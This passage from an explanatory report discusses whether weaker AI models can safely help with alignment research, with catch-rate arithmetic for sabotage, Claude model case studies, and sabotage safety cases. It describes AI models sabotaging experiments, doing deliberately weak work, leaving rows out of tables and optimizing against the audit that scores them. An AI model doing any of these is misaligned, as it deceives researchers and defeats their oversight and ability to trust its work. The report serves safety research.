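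Anthropic had anticipated that arguments based on a model's inability to commit sabotage would not last. Its recommendations for the industry allow a developer's first safety case on sabotage to rely heavily on the model's limits while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to add monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence about what the model is inclined to do.

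### Can a limited model help prepare for its successors?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help develop their successors can give alignment researchers similar help. The hope is that some model will be capable enough to help while still too weak to mislead the people it works for.

The best argument for this hope is that checking lets an unreliable assistant do useful research but makes it hard for the same assistant to succeed at sabotage. Suppose only 10% of an assistant's proposals work, but an evaluator reliably recognizes the ones that do. If the assistant makes 50 proposals, the chance that at least one works is over 99%. Now suppose each time it attempts sabotage, it has a 10% chance of succeeding unnoticed, a 50% chance of getting caught and a 40% chance of failing unnoticed. If it keeps trying, its chance of succeeding before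 someone catches it is about 17%.

In an early example, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It contained about 2,400 examples, which one person could read in 40 hours at a minute each. Shah and colleagues give a reason to expect that such help could continue. They assume that general ability will not jump suddenly without a large increase in inputs such as computing power, so developers can test their methods as models improve and need to plan only for the next several steps.

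Skeptics can reply that the most important research has no reliable evaluator. If nobody can tell which of the 50 proposals is good, the team has to guess, and its chance of success falls back to 10%. Sabotage also becomes harder to catch. If reviewers catch 1% of attempts instead of 50%, an assistant that keeps trying succeeds before being caught about 91% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow because more capable agents produce more complex work, which is harder for people to judge.

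The two case studies strengthen the skeptics' argument. The agents had the engineering skill to run real experiments, and so perhaps to spoil one, but lacked the judgment to answer an open question. A model might therefore be able to do harm before it can help with the hardest problems. Doing deliberately weak work or leaving a row out of a table takes even less skill. But poor judgment limits targeted sabotage, since an agent that can't tell which experiments matter will struggle to choose which result to reverse.

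For faults that people can already measure, the evidence supports the hope, at least over small steps. Even there, the Sonnet 5 result is limited, because the agent optimized against the same kind of audit that produced its final score, and the audit covered only ten faults. There is no comparable success on open-ended safety research. Whether the hope extends to such research depends largely on how far developers can turn it into work with an independent score. Chen and colleagues expect progress to be slow on faults that appear only when an agent works for days, since each attempted fix would need long runs to evaluate.

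The researchers plan to repeat the case studies with newer models and more papers. If an author accepts an agent's paper, that will be good evidence that models can help with open questions. The team using that model would then have to repeat its tampering tests, since it could no longer rely on the agent's poor judgment.
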